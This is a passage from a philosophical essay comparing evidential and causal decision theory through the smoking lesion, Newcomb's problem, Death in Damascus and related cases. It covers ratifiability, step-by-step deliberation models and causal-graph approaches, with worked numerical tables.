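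This works because the shop's opening hours have nothing to do with lesions. If fewer than about 60% of the people who decide to smoke and then fail to do so had the lesion, refraining would score higher than −40 and smoking would not be ratifiable. Bas van Fraassen raised this problem with a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to confess, and confessing is better for each whatever the other does. But the prisoners are so alike that whatever stops one from carrying out a decision to confess tends to stop the other too, so staying silent is the only ratifiable act. Sobel reports that Jeffrey relied on ratifiability in 1981 but by 1983 had given up on it as a general solution because of such cases.

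Sobel finds van Fraassen's case contrived, because something like a truck or a stroke typically stops people from doing what they have decided, and it would hardly hit both prisoners at once. But a slip that indicates the lesion is easy to imagine. Many people who resolve not to smoke do so anyway, and the lesion may well make them do it. If more than about 36% of those who smoke after deciding to refrain have the lesion, smoking scores below −20 in the bottom row of the table, and refraining becomes ratifiable as well.

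Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, uses a definition of ratifiability that works even if nobody ever slips. The agent divides the possibilities into states that she can't influence, finds the probability of each state given that she does A, and uses those probabilities to evaluate all her options. With "lesion" and "no lesion" as the states, this gives the four scores in the table. But picking the states takes causal judgement. As Skyrms points out, an agent who has them can apply CDT's formula directly and doesn't need ratifiability. Jeffrey had introduced ratifiability so that EDT could do without causal notions.

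### Cases with no ratifiable act, or more than one

Skyrms describes two demons, each of which predicts the agent's choice perfectly. The Mean Demon penalizes her for doing what it predicted, with a loss of 50 for the first act and 100 for the second, and takes nothing otherwise. Whichever act she supposes she has chosen, she would rather have chosen the other, so neither is ratifiable. The Nice Demon rewards her for doing what it predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and gives nothing otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable, even though the first pays half as much as the second.

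In the Mean Demon's case, Skyrms says that an agent who foresees the problem may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (Weirich 1986) discusses William Harper's rule for cases with several ratifiable acts. The agent discards the unratifiable options and takes whichever of the rest has the highest expected utility at the last moment for deliberation.

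An evidentialist who adopts Harper's rule gets 2 from the Nice Demon. But in the smoking case where the lesion causes relapses, both acts are ratifiable, so under the rule she compares their ordinary evidential scores. These are about −40 for smoking and −20 for refraining, so she refrains.

An act may be wrong even if it is the only ratifiable one. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, a cinema-goer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal when and only when there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly go to the lobby only if the signal influences her. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't.

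Given a decision to go, she would be nearly sure that there is popcorn, so going is ratifiable. Given a decision to stay, going anyway would suggest that the signal had overcome her decision, so going still looks better and staying isn't ratifiable. Sobel thinks that she should obviously stay, because she is nearly sure that there is no popcorn. The better act here depends on whether there is popcorn, whereas in the lesion problem smoking is better with or without the lesion.

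A causal decision theorist may also reject ratifiability as a test of rational choice. Brad Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses an example by Eells and Harper in which an agent has three options and an accurate predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not-C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

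Only B is ratifiable. If the agent chose A, the forecast was probably "not C", so B would have been better, and if she chose C, A would have been better. EDT recommends C, which has an expected value of about 4, compared with about 3 for B and about 1 for A. If she is 90% confident at the outset that the predictor forecast C, CDT recommends A, with an expected value of 4.6. Armendt thinks that she should then choose A, and that being happy with one's choice afterwards is pleasant but isn't what makes it correct.

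### The state of mind behind the decision

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells keeps EDT's rule unchanged and argues that maximizing conditional expected utility gives the same prescriptions as CDT in the supposed counterexamples. The agent conditions on the metatickle, which includes her beliefs, her desires and her provisional inclination. If the lesion affects her decision only through these, then once she knows them, her decision gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

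This removes the correlation between the lesion and her *decision*. To remove the correlation with her *act*, Eells also needs an assumption about slips, which Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Let T be her state of mind. Then

P(decides to refrain but smokes | T, L) = P(decides to smoke but refrains | T, L),

and likewise for people without the lesion. The slips in the two directions cancel, so within each group people smoke exactly as often as they decide to.

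The assumption fails in the earlier example in which about 76% of people with the lesion who decide to refrain smoke anyway, since nobody slips the other way. Eells and Elliott Sober replied to such cases in 1986, arguing that if something will force the agent's act to match the state whatever she decides, standards of rational decision don't apply to her, and that they apply less the closer she comes to this. Armendt objects that most asymmetric slips fall far short of making the act inevitable. In the example, about a quarter of the people with the lesion who decide to refrain succeed, as does everyone without it, so they surely have something to decide.

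### Deliberation in steps

Huttegger finds a more basic gap in Eells's and Jeffrey's arguments. Jeffrey said that an agent acts on the credences she has at the end of deliberation, but neither he nor Eells adequately explained how she gets from her initial credences to those. Skyrms had supplied an account in the 1980s, in which the agent goes through a loop:

1. She calculates the expected utility of each act from her current credences.
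2. She becomes more confident that she will do whichever act scores higher.
3. She treats this new inclination as evidence and revises her other credences.
4. She recalculates with the revised credences, and continues until nothing changes.

As before, w and v are her credences that she has the lesion given that she smokes and given that she refrains. Her act stops being evidence about the lesion if w and v become equal. That can happen only if her state of mind eventually contains all the evidence her act gives about the lesion, and step 3 changes w and v themselves.

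If the loop changes only her credence that she will smoke, it doesn't change which act scores higher. With w at 0.8 and v at 0.2, smoking scores −40 and refraining −20 in every round, and she grows steadily more certain that she will refrain.

Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap between w and v is widest when she is most undecided and shrinks continuously to zero as she approaches certainty about either act. He meant this to capture Eells's idea that an agent who has nearly decided knows what is motivating her.

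The loop can then get stuck. Suppose that w and v always add up to 1, and that the gap is 2.4 × s × (1 − s), where s is her credence that she will smoke. The gap is 0.6 when she thinks smoking and refraining equally likely, and it shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either. She starts at s = 0.5, where refraining is better by 20, so she leans towards refraining. As she does, the gap narrows and smoking looks less bad. When s has fallen to about 0.08, the gap is 0.18, both acts score −30.5, and she has no reason to move either way. If she leaned a little further towards refraining, smoking would become better and she would lean back. She ends up fairly confident that she will refrain, but her act is still evidence about the lesion. She would end up certain that she will smoke only if she started out more than about 92% confident of it.

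Skyrms found the same thing in Newcomb's problem, where the agent ends up nearly sure that she will take one box but, in his words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Eells answered in 1984 by adding an urgency to act, which makes the agent avoid indecision as time runs short. Huttegger objects that urgency isn't part of an agent's beliefs or desires about the outcomes, so Eells was building a new decision theory. It's also unclear that urgency helps, because a smoker who is stuck at an 8% probability of smoking and has to become certain either way is much closer to refraining.

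### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that the agent leans towards whichever act currently scores higher, but drops the assumption that the gap between w and v depends on how undecided she is. Instead, they move towards each other while she deliberates, whatever her inclination, and once they are equal they stay equal. The idea is that she keeps learning about her own attitudes even when her options are tied.

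To see the effect, start the smoker at s = 0.5 with w = 0.8 and v = 0.2 again. Let the gap shrink by a quarter after each calculation, and let the odds of an act rise by 5% for every unit by which it is ahead. (These speeds are arbitrary.)

| Calculation | w | v | Smoking | Refraining | Credence that she will smoke, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −40 | −20 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −34.1 | −26.6 | 12% |
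| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | −30.8 | −30.3 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.43 | −29.7 | −31.4 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −27.5 | −33.9 | 25% |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −26.8 | −34.6 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −26.6 | −34.9 | 94% |

Huttegger's agent leans towards refraining at first, then towards smoking. The acts are nearly tied at the fifth calculation, where Skyrms's agent would stop. Huttegger's agent continues because w and v still differ, which means she has more to learn. Her scores end up almost the same as CDT's, −26.5 and −35.

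Huttegger proves a general result of this kind for Newcomb's problem without assuming particular speeds. If the agent follows Skyrms's rule, the two conditional credences converge, and nothing else affects the process, she becomes certain that she will take both boxes, wherever she starts. The final even odds arise only because w and v are made to add up to 1. If they vary separately, she still takes both boxes, but her final confidence about the money depends on further details.

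The main weakness is that the model assumes that w and v converge. It's unclear why thinking about smoking should reveal anything about the lesion. Everything in the table follows by arithmetic from the first row. Someone with the lesion and someone without it, starting from the same credences and utilities, would go through the same twenty calculations, so she can't learn from the swings in her inclination which of the two she is. If she knew her starting point and her decision rule, she could have predicted her act and should have set w and v equal immediately. She needs the long process only if she doesn't know her starting point, and then she has to learn from it what she believes and wants.

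Wolfgang Schwarz has a related doubt about step 2. Discovering that an act has higher expected utility is supposed to make the agent slightly more confident that she will do it. In *Back to ratificationism?*, a blog post otherwise sympathetic to Skyrms's picture, Schwarz asks why exactly this response is rational.

Skyrms also proved that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation makes EDT and CDT agree from every starting point. Suppose the agent in the Nice Demon case is certain that the demon's prediction matches her act. If she later gave some probability to a mismatch, a bettor could exploit her by getting a bet on a mismatch from her for free and then selling it back to her at a positive price. To stay coherent, she must therefore remain certain of the match, so the correlation survives however long she thinks. Her evidential scores for the two acts stay at 1 and 2, whereas an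 agent who has settled on the first act should score them at 1 and 0 under CDT. A smoker who is certain that all and only people with the lesion will smoke is in the same position, because w must stay at 1 and v at 0.

Huttegger doesn't claim that w and v always converge. He says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts as correct. If she suspects that something else influences her, such as a lesion that makes people rationalize giving in, her deliberation may leave part of the correlation in place. In reply to Lewis's complaint about partly rational agents, he says that decision theorists should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that CDT also demands a lot, since its users have to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. That is fair, but a causal decision theorist in the lesion case can be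 quite confused about her own motives and still see that she should smoke.

### Death in Damascus

Khan tests Huttegger's method on a problem in which the better act depends on a prediction of where the agent will be. Death tells Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down where he predicts she will be, and his predictions are reliable. Survival adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the story to Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper and notes that Skyrms's Mean Demon has the same form.

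| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death predicts either choice with 99% reliability, naive EDT scores staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9. Tereza will probably die either way, so she may as well save the fare. Under CDT, she can't settle on either choice. Once she is confident that she will stay, Death is probably in Damascus and fleeing looks better, and the reverse happens once she is confident that she will flee. Some causal decision theorists conclude that she should use a chance device that gives her slightly less than an even chance of fleeing. Khan gives that chance as 0.474, though the payoffs in this case and a reliability of 99% give about 0.449.

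Let x be Tereza's credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y her credence that Death is there given that she flees. Staying scores 10x and fleeing scores 9 − 10y, so the two acts tie when x + y = 0.9.

How x and y converge now matters, and Huttegger leaves this open. Khan proposes a "shortest path", in which they move towards each other by equal amounts and meet at their average. This seems a sensible way to specify how the metatickle develops, because Tereza has no more reason to trust one of her initial figures than the other. But equal and opposite changes keep x + y constant, so the difference between the two scores stays constant too. In the example above, x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99, and both move to 0.5. Staying ends with a score of 5 and fleeing with 4, so she stays.

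Now suppose that Death is only 85% reliable about people who flee. The sum is then 0.86, and both credences move to 0.43. This gives 4.3 for staying and 4.7 for fleeing, so Tereza flees. If the sum is exactly 0.9, her inclination never changes. The method therefore has no single answer to Death in Damascus. On the shortest path, twenty rounds of reflection bring her back to whatever naive EDT recommended in the first round.

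She would agree with the causal decision theorists who would randomize only if x and y converged in some other way and her inclination reached exactly the right value at the moment they met, a combination Khan considers contrived.

The smoking case doesn't have this problem. Once w and v are equal, smoking is better by 6 + 5w, which is positive whatever w is, so it doesn't matter how they came to be equal. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is likewise better by $1,000 once the agent's act is no longer evidence about the money. Khan generalizes this into a test that one can apply before any deliberation. The details of the convergence matter unless one act is better at every point where the two credences are equal.

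An evidentialist could deny that Death in Damascus is a failure. She may never have wanted to agree with CDT about a problem where CDT itself doesn't easily yield a settled answer, and she may think Tereza is right to save the fare. This is reasonable, but it means giving up Eells's broader claim that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT in general.

### Having to act before the process has finished

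The smoker doesn't need w and v to become equal. As Huttegger notes, they only have to get close enough for her inclination to turn round. How close depends on the stakes:

| | Largest gap at which EDT agrees with CDT |
|---|---|
| Smoking protects against cancer (w + v = 1) | 0.18 |
| Smoking is pleasant but has no effect on cancer | 0.02 |
| Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 0.001 |

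The second row uses the same utilities as the first, with a cancer risk of 50% with the lesion and 5% without it. At the speeds assumed above, an agent in that version first finds smoking better at the thirteenth calculation, when she is already about 99% confident that she will refrain. She needs more than a hundred calculations to think she is more likely to smoke than to refrain. She also has to know her conditional credences to within two percentage points throughout, and in Newcomb's problem to within a tenth of a point, but few people know their credences that precisely.

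If she has to act early, under EDT she should choose by her current credences. In the protective version, that means refraining if time runs out before the sixth calculation and smoking if it runs out later. Under Harper's rule she should smoke at any stage, provided that slips are no evidence about the lesion, because smoking is then the only ratifiable act. This rule takes much less work, since it requires one comparison for each act and no monitoring. But an agent who follows it at the third calculation chooses an act that scores −34.1 over one that scores −26.6, so she no longer maximizes conditional expected utility.

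EDT also gives her a reason to stop deliberating early, just as it gave her a reason to avoid a scan. She values refraining at once at −20. If she can foresee that further deliberation would end with her smoking, with even odds of having the lesion, she values continuing to deliberate at −26.5 (assuming that continuing is no evidence about the lesion). Huttegger avoids this problem by adopting James Joyce's principle that a fully rational decision must rest on all the information that deliberation can provide. The repair therefore depends on a principle that she would break here by following EDT's formula.

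## Which correlations to drop, and how large a model is needed

The smoker who deliberates in steps begins with a credence of 0.8 that she has the lesion if she smokes and 0.2 if she refrains. She took both figures from the records of 1,000 other people. If she had no good reason to apply them to herself, she could drop them without a long deliberation. So an evidentialist has to explain where an agent's conditional probabilities should come from.

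### Three ways to use the records

The online critic who complained that EDT cannot distinguish being a smoker from choosing to start also described three ways an evidentialist could use such records. She can use only the data on people like herself, use all the data unchanged, or use all the data but drop some of the correlations.

People like her would be people who know the statistics and decide by EDT, and the records may not include any. Even if they do, followers of EDT with the same credences and utilities all do the same thing. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, half with the lesion, and all of them refrained. Her credence v, that she has the lesion given that she refrains, becomes 0.5. But her choice also depends on w, her credence that she has the lesion given that she smokes, and the data don't determine w because nobody in the group smoked. If she sets w to 0.8, the figure for the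 general population, smoking scores −40 and refraining −35, so she refrains. If she reasons that the lesion made no difference to what these people did, and sets w to 0.5 as well, smoking scores −26.5, so she smokes.

Naive EDT uses all the data unchanged and scores smoking at −40 and refraining at −20. In the critic's view, most attempts to rescue EDT instead drop some correlations. Such an attempt has to specify which ones. In the version where smoking protects against cancer, the records show that smoking is correlated with the lesion and, among people with the same lesion status, with *less* cancer. If she ignores the second correlation, she gives everyone with the lesion a 52% risk of cancer and everyone without it a 9% risk, the averages for the two groups.

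| Correlations she keeps | Smoking | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −40 | −20 |
| Only smoking with less cancer | −26.5 | −35 |
| Only smoking with the lesion | −42.4 | −17.6 |
| Neither | −29.5 | −30.5 |

Each row comes from a coherent set of credences, and EDT's formula doesn't determine which one to use. Most people would pick the second row because they know what the words "smoking", "lesion" and "cancer" mean. If the records were three unlabelled columns of zeros and ones, nobody could tell which row was right.

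The fact that she is calculating, while few of the recorded smokers did, doesn't justify dropping the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Few of the smokers whom cigarettes protected calculated either, so she would have to drop the correlation between smoking and protection for the same reason, and she wants to keep that one.

### Drunkenness and cliffs

The critic supports this point with a second example, the plain version of the lesion problem, in which the risk of cancer is 50% with the lesion and 5% without it, whether or not one smokes. Of the 500 smokers in the population, 400 have the lesion and 205 get cancer. Of the 500 non-smokers, 100 have the lesion and 70 get cancer.

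Imagine a party of 1,000 guests beside a dangerous cliff. Of the 500 drunk guests, 400 fall and 205 die. Of the 500 sober guests, 100 fall and 70 die. (A few guests die without falling.) These figures can match the lesion table in every cell, with drunkenness in place of smoking, falls in place of lesions and deaths in place of cancers. If death, like cancer, has a utility of −100 and getting drunk, like smoking, has a utility of 1, naive EDT scores the act at −40 and abstaining at −14 in both cases. Abstaining is the better choice at the cliff. In the lesion case, however, the agent's risk of cancer is 27.5% whether or not she smokes, so smoking should score −26.5 and refraining −27.5.

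None of the guests decided to drink by calculating expected utility. If that let the smoker drop the correlation between smoking and the lesion, it would also let a new guest drop the correlation between drinking and falling. He could then drink as much as he liked, which is absurd. The right reason for treating the two cases differently is causal. How she came to smoke may make a great deal of difference to whether she has the lesion, whereas how he came to drink makes no difference to his balance.

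An evidentialist might instead rely on the order of events, dropping correlations between her act and earlier facts and keeping correlations with later ones. This rule handles both examples, because the lesion came before the smoking and the fall came after the drinking. But it fails if the records leave out the lesion, because cancer comes after smoking and she would keep the correlation between them. The rule would also make her ignore the correlation between her choice and the earlier prediction in Newcomb's problem, which many evidentialists want to keep.

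She might do better to collect more correlations. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) explains that if one quantity screens off two others from each other, their correlations fit three causal structures. The screening quantity may be a common cause of the other two, or it may lie on a causal path from one to the other, in either direction. A fourth quantity can help decide between these structures. Suppose cigarettes cost more in some towns, for reasons unrelated to anyone's health, and fewer people smoke there. If the lesion causes smoking, it should be equally common whatever cigarettes cost, but if smoking causes the lesion, it should be rarer where they cost more. Likewise, there should be fewer falls at parties where beer is expensive.

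So an evidentialist can sometimes work out the causal arrows from correlations alone, if she assumes that correlated quantities have a causal link, that uncorrelated ones don't, and that her data include every common cause. Papineau once held that causal structure is just a sufficiently rich pattern of correlations, but he now rejects this because the first two assumptions have exceptions. For instance, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London are correlated because both have risen since 1800, but neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

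Papineau also distinguishes predicting from choosing. The plain correlation between smoking and cancer is a good basis for predicting who will get cancer, even if a gene causes both. When choosing, he says, an agent should compare people who are alike in the other causes of the outcome, then average the differences. In the protective version, smoking lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for people with the lesion and by 5 for people without it, so by 7.5 on average. Judged by the plain correlation, smoking would appear to raise the risk by 21 percentage points.

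Papineau's reason is that a rational choice has to influence the chance of what the agent wants. A committed evidentialist denies that, so his distinction won't persuade her. The distinction has more force against someone who wants EDT to recommend smoking, since she already agrees that the 21-point difference is the wrong figure for her decision.

### A model that includes the records and the agent

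A defender of EDT can instead reply that every decision theory needs an assumption about how the people in a table of frequencies relate to the person choosing before it can turn the table into advice. One such assumption, usually a bad one, is that the agent's probabilities equal the frequencies in the table. Another is that the agent's choice is an intervention on a particular causal graph and the table supplies the graph's numbers. An agent can use this second assumption with EDT's formula. On this view, EDT doesn't specify which correlations to drop because the agent's model determines that.

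*Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) shows in detail how such a model works. It starts with data on 850 patients who received one of two treatments. A third variable, Z, divides the patients into two groups.

| Patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Z = 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
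| Everyone | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

Treatment 1 does better in each group but slightly worse overall, so which treatment is better depends on the causal graph. If Z influences both the treatment and the outcome, as age might, giving everybody treatment 1 would help 64% of them, while treatment 0 would help 44%. If the treatment changes Z, as it might change blood pressure a week later, the totals in the bottom row are the ones to use, and treatment 0 is slightly better.

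Lattimore and Rohde put the recorded patients and the next patient into one probability model. They draw the causal graph for the recorded patients and give each variable a parameter, an unknown number or set of numbers that fixes how likely its values are given its direct causes. Then they draw a second copy of the graph for the next patient, with the arrows into the treatment removed, and use the same parameters in both copies for every variable except the treatment. From there, they need only Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to learn about the parameters from the records and make a prediction for the next patient under each treatment.

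The smoker should therefore drop whatever governed how people in the records came to smoke, and keep everything else: how common the lesion is, and how smoking and the lesion affect the risk of cancer. Likewise, the guest at the cliff should drop whatever governed how people came to drink, and keep the effect of drinking on falls.

Judea Pearl argued that probability theory cannot express even everyday knowledge, such as that mud doesn't cause rain. Lattimore and Rohde's model can express this, but only because they build into it what an intervention changes and what it leaves alone. Recorded frequencies don't contain that information, as Pearl says, but an agent who has it can predict the intervention's effects by ordinary conditioning, as Lattimore and Rohde say.

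However, the new patient's treatment has no probability in this model, just as Dawid's regime indicator has none in his. An evidentialist would still have to assign a probability to her own act and justify treating that act as independent of the lesion.

### Leaving a system alone

Vassend argues that this kind of repair is incomplete, using a case with no misleading correlation between the agent's act and the outcome. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, you know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. Leaving it alone is the better choice, because that won't change how it works and tinkering will probably make it worse.

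In Vassend's formal version, a system has a hidden state U and a component X. Each has two possible settings, and the system works only when they match. Suppose the two states of U are equally likely and X matches U 90% of the time, because U normally controls X. You can force X into either setting or go to see a film. If you force X, it no longer responds to U, so the system works only half the time. If you go to the film, the system works 90% of the time.

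Here, which correlation the agent should drop depends on the act she is considering. She should drop the correlation between X and U when she considers forcing X, but keep it when she considers going to the film, because it is the reason the system works. If she dropped it in both cases, the film would also score 0.5 and she would have no reason to leave the system alone. This doesn't come up in the usual lesion problem because, as Vassend points out, the two acts there change the graph in the same way.

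He puts the difficulty as a conflict between two claims that he takes to be obviously true. The first is that your credence that the system will work stays the same when you suppose that you leave it alone. The second is that it falls when you suppose that you interfere in either way. In EDT, your overall credence must be an average of your credences conditional on each act, weighted by how likely you think each act is. If leaving the system alone matches the average and both kinds of interference fall below it, the numbers can't average out. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that you will force X one way and a 10% chance that you will force it the other. Your overall credence that the system will work is then

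0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

so supposing that you leave it alone raises your credence from 0.82 to 0.9.

Vassend's proof doesn't require you to have credences about your own acts, only that your other credences be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to those acts. He doesn't mention the one exception, which is that both claims can be true if the assignment gives probability 1 to leaving the system alone, because the two kinds of interference then have no weight in the average. That assignment would suit someone who has no thought of interfering, but not someone deciding whether to.

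An evidentialist can reject the first claim and say that leaving the system alone is mildly good news, because she might have meddled with it. She still gets the right verdict. Vassend accepts this but thinks it has serious drawbacks. The evidentialist can no longer match her credence that the computer will work to how often it has worked, and she has to estimate how likely she is to meddle before she can predict anything that her meddling could affect.

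This drawback seems smaller than he suggests. The computer's record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered with it, so it supports a credence *conditional* on leaving it alone, and she can set that to 0.9. If there is a 20% chance that she will tinker, 0.82 is also a better forecast than 0.9. Vassend objects that this approach needs two probability distributions, one for the undisturbed system and one that includes the agent's acts, and that an evidentialist has no reason to keep both. But she can combine them in a single distribution by adding a regime variable, which records whether X arose in the usual way or someone set it. She then gets the distribution for the undisturbed system by conditioning on "idle".

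He argues more convincingly that she can't justify these conditional credences without causal reasoning. She has to know that U still controls X if she goes to the film, but not if X is forced. Conditioning on common causes doesn't give her this knowledge.

The smoker has a third option of this kind, which is to stop deliberating and let whatever usually determines whether people smoke determine whether she does. In the protective version, that gives her a 30.5% chance of cancer and an even chance of the pleasure of smoking. It scores −30, which is better than making herself refrain (−35) but worse than making herself smoke (−26.5).

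### When EDT and CDT use the same numbers

Vassend's case again raises the problem he warned about, that EDT and CDT coincide if evidentialists may justify their probabilities however they like. The smoker could then stipulate CDT's figures for her risk of cancer. Presumably no evidentialist would call this a solution, so there must be limits on what counts as an evidential justification for a probability.

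It is reasonable to require at least that an agent's conditional credences fit what she knows about people who chose in the way she is choosing. Among the 1,000 careful deliberators, doctors found the lesion in 80% of those who chose to smoke. If an agent knows this and has no reason to think she is different, but stipulates that w is 0.5, she is making a bad prediction about herself, and she would lose money betting on predictions like it. A causal decision theorist can accept 0.8 as the right prediction and smoke anyway, because her formula doesn't use it. So EDT and CDT still differ when such evidence exists, even if an evidentialist can use CDT's figures when it doesn't.

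Conversely, a theory can sound causal but agree with EDT. Dorothy Edgington proposed in 2011 that an agent should weight each consequence of an act by the probability that the act would bring it about, *conditional on her doing it*. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that this theory gives every act the same expected value as EDT does.

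Mohajeri's example is a lesion case in which 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. A long life is worth 10 more than a short one, and the joy of smoking is worth 1. Edgington scores smoking at 11 and quitting at 0, because smoking never shortens anyone's life and quitting never lengthens it. But her theory assigns weights to whole outcomes, such as "a short life with the joy of smoking". Mohajeri argues that because smoking causes the joy, it influences that outcome as a whole. The outcome's weight is then the probability of a short life given smoking, which is 0.6. Smoking therefore scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as in naive EDT.

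The general argument starts from the fact that if an act happens and causes a consequence, the consequence happens. Given the act, the probability that it causes the consequence therefore can't exceed the probability that the consequence happens. But one can describe every consequence in enough detail to include something the act causes. The act influences any such consequence that follows it, so the two probabilities are equal.

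The weak point is the assumption that causing part of an outcome counts as causing, or at least influencing, the whole. Someone who hums during an earthquake causes the humming, but it would be odd to say that she causes the whole outcome, an earthquake accompanied by humming. Mohajeri finds the assumption plausible but also gives an argument that doesn't need it. The probabilities of the consequences given the act add up to 1. If any of Edgington's weights were smaller than the corresponding probability, her weights would add up to less than 1, and the formula would no longer give an average over the possible outcomes. So anyone who rejects the assumption still has to repair the formula.

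Mohajeri counts inaction as an act with effects, since quitting causes the absence of joy. By this standard, going to a film influences the outcome "the computer works and I have seen a film". Vassend treats the film as irrelevant to the computer. Both may be right, because they are asking about different outcomes.

Mohajeri's argument doesn't affect the versions of CDT that Lewis and Skyrms proposed. In those versions, supposing that she smokes doesn't change the agent's probability of having the lesion. In Edgington's formula that probability can change, which is enough to bring back EDT's verdict, regardless of the formula's causal language.

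### Separating the theory from the agent's beliefs

When an agent who follows EDT does badly, the fault may lie with her decision rule or with her beliefs. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates them by giving each its own place in a causal model. The objective population is a set of equations, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on an error term that covers everything else. An agent is one particular combination of error terms. One variable, M, represents her subjective model of the population, and another, D, represents the decision theory she follows. EDT and CDT are then rules for getting from M to an act:

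- if D is EDT, she does the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; M);
- if D is CDT, she does the act a with the highest E(U(a); M).

E stands for expected value, and U(a) is the utility that would result if something outside the model set her act to a. The M in each formula shows that these are the agent's estimates, which may be wrong.

Sjölander also complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. He imagines a policymaker who can get everybody to adopt the same decision theory, for example through education, and asks which theory would lead to the highest average utility. His measure is E(U(d)), the expected utility if the decision theory D were set to d for everyone.

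In the protective version of the lesion problem, if all 1,000 people adopt naive EDT and use the population figures, they all refrain from smoking, 350 of them get cancer, and the average utility is −35. If they all adopt CDT, they all smoke, 275 get cancer, and the average utility is −26.5. Sjölander proves that CDT always does at least as well as EDT by this measure, assuming that each theory's followers have correct estimates of the quantities it uses and that a decision theory affects people's utility only through what they do. The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem.

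The followers of naive EDT expected −20 and got −35. Their estimate was accurate for the people who refrained before the policy, because only a fifth of them had the lesion. Once everybody refrains, half of the people refraining have it. Sjölander notices "a touch of circularity" here, since EDT's estimate conditions on acts that the estimate helps to determine. He answers that reality may match the estimate once everyone has acted, but in the lesion problem it doesn't.

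This result doesn't count against repaired EDT, because Sjölander defines EDT by averages over the population, which makes it naive EDT. If the policymaker taught everyone to set w and v to 0.5, they would all smoke and average −26.5, as they would under CDT. An evidentialist might also question the measure, which compares what adopting each theory would *cause*. She could say this already assumes that causal influence is what matters.

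By the same measure, Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. Its followers maximize their own utility rather than the population's average. He imagines a population in which some people, say 70%, are better off smoking and the rest are better off abstaining. CDT, as he defines it, has everyone smoke and gives 70% of them the better result, while personal decision theory gives it to all of them. But the proof assumes that each person knows exactly what either act would do to her. Anyone who knew that would obviously choose well, and the smoker's decision is difficult only because she doesn't know it.

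### Counting the numbers

The critic granted that an evidentialist can always get the right advice by enlarging her probability distribution to include every intervention, but objected that this takes far too much memory and data.

Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no variables, each with at most two direct causes. A variable with two direct causes needs four probabilities, one for each combination of its causes' values. Because the causal graph has no loops, at least one variable has no direct causes and needs only one probability, and another has at most one direct cause and needs at most two. The other eight need at most four each, so the model needs at most 35 numbers. A table that ignores the graph and lists the probability of every combination of the ten variables needs 1,023 numbers, since there are 1,024 combinations and their probabilities add up to 1.

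If we allow interventions on all ten variables, each variable can be idle, set to yes or set to no, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 regimes. A separate table of 1,023 numbers for each regime would take about 60 million numbers. But a table needn't cover variables that its regime has fixed. Leaving those out reduces the total to 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 989,527, which is still almost 25,000 times as many as the graph needs.

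The graph needs no extra numbers for any of these regimes, because an intervention only replaces some of the existing ones with 1 or 0.

| Model of ten variables | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Causal graph, with any interventions | at most 40 |
| Causal graph, plus the agent's credences about one regime variable | at most 42 |
| One table without interventions | 1,023 |
| Separate tables for the three regimes of one variable, plus her credences about them | 2,047 |
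| Separate tables for all 59,049 regimes | 989,527 |

The smoker is making only one choice, so she needs only one regime variable. Adding it to the graph requires two more numbers, her credences in two of the three regimes (the third follows from those). In the lesion problem, which has three variables, the total rises from seven numbers to nine. Even without the graph, one regime variable only about doubles the size of the table. The totals become huge when someone both allows for every intervention and discards the causal structure that the regimes share.

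An evidentialist can keep the causal graph and use it as a compact way of writing down her credences, including the assumption that people with the same smoking and lesion status have the same risk of cancer in every regime. The critic anticipated this and replied that anyone who adopts those assumptions might as well use CDT. The evidentialist can answer that both theories need the same credences and differ only in what they do with them. But she can then no longer claim, as Schwarz did on EDT's behalf, that her calculations are simpler. That claim holds for naive EDT, which needs two frequencies and no graph.

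### Learning from the records

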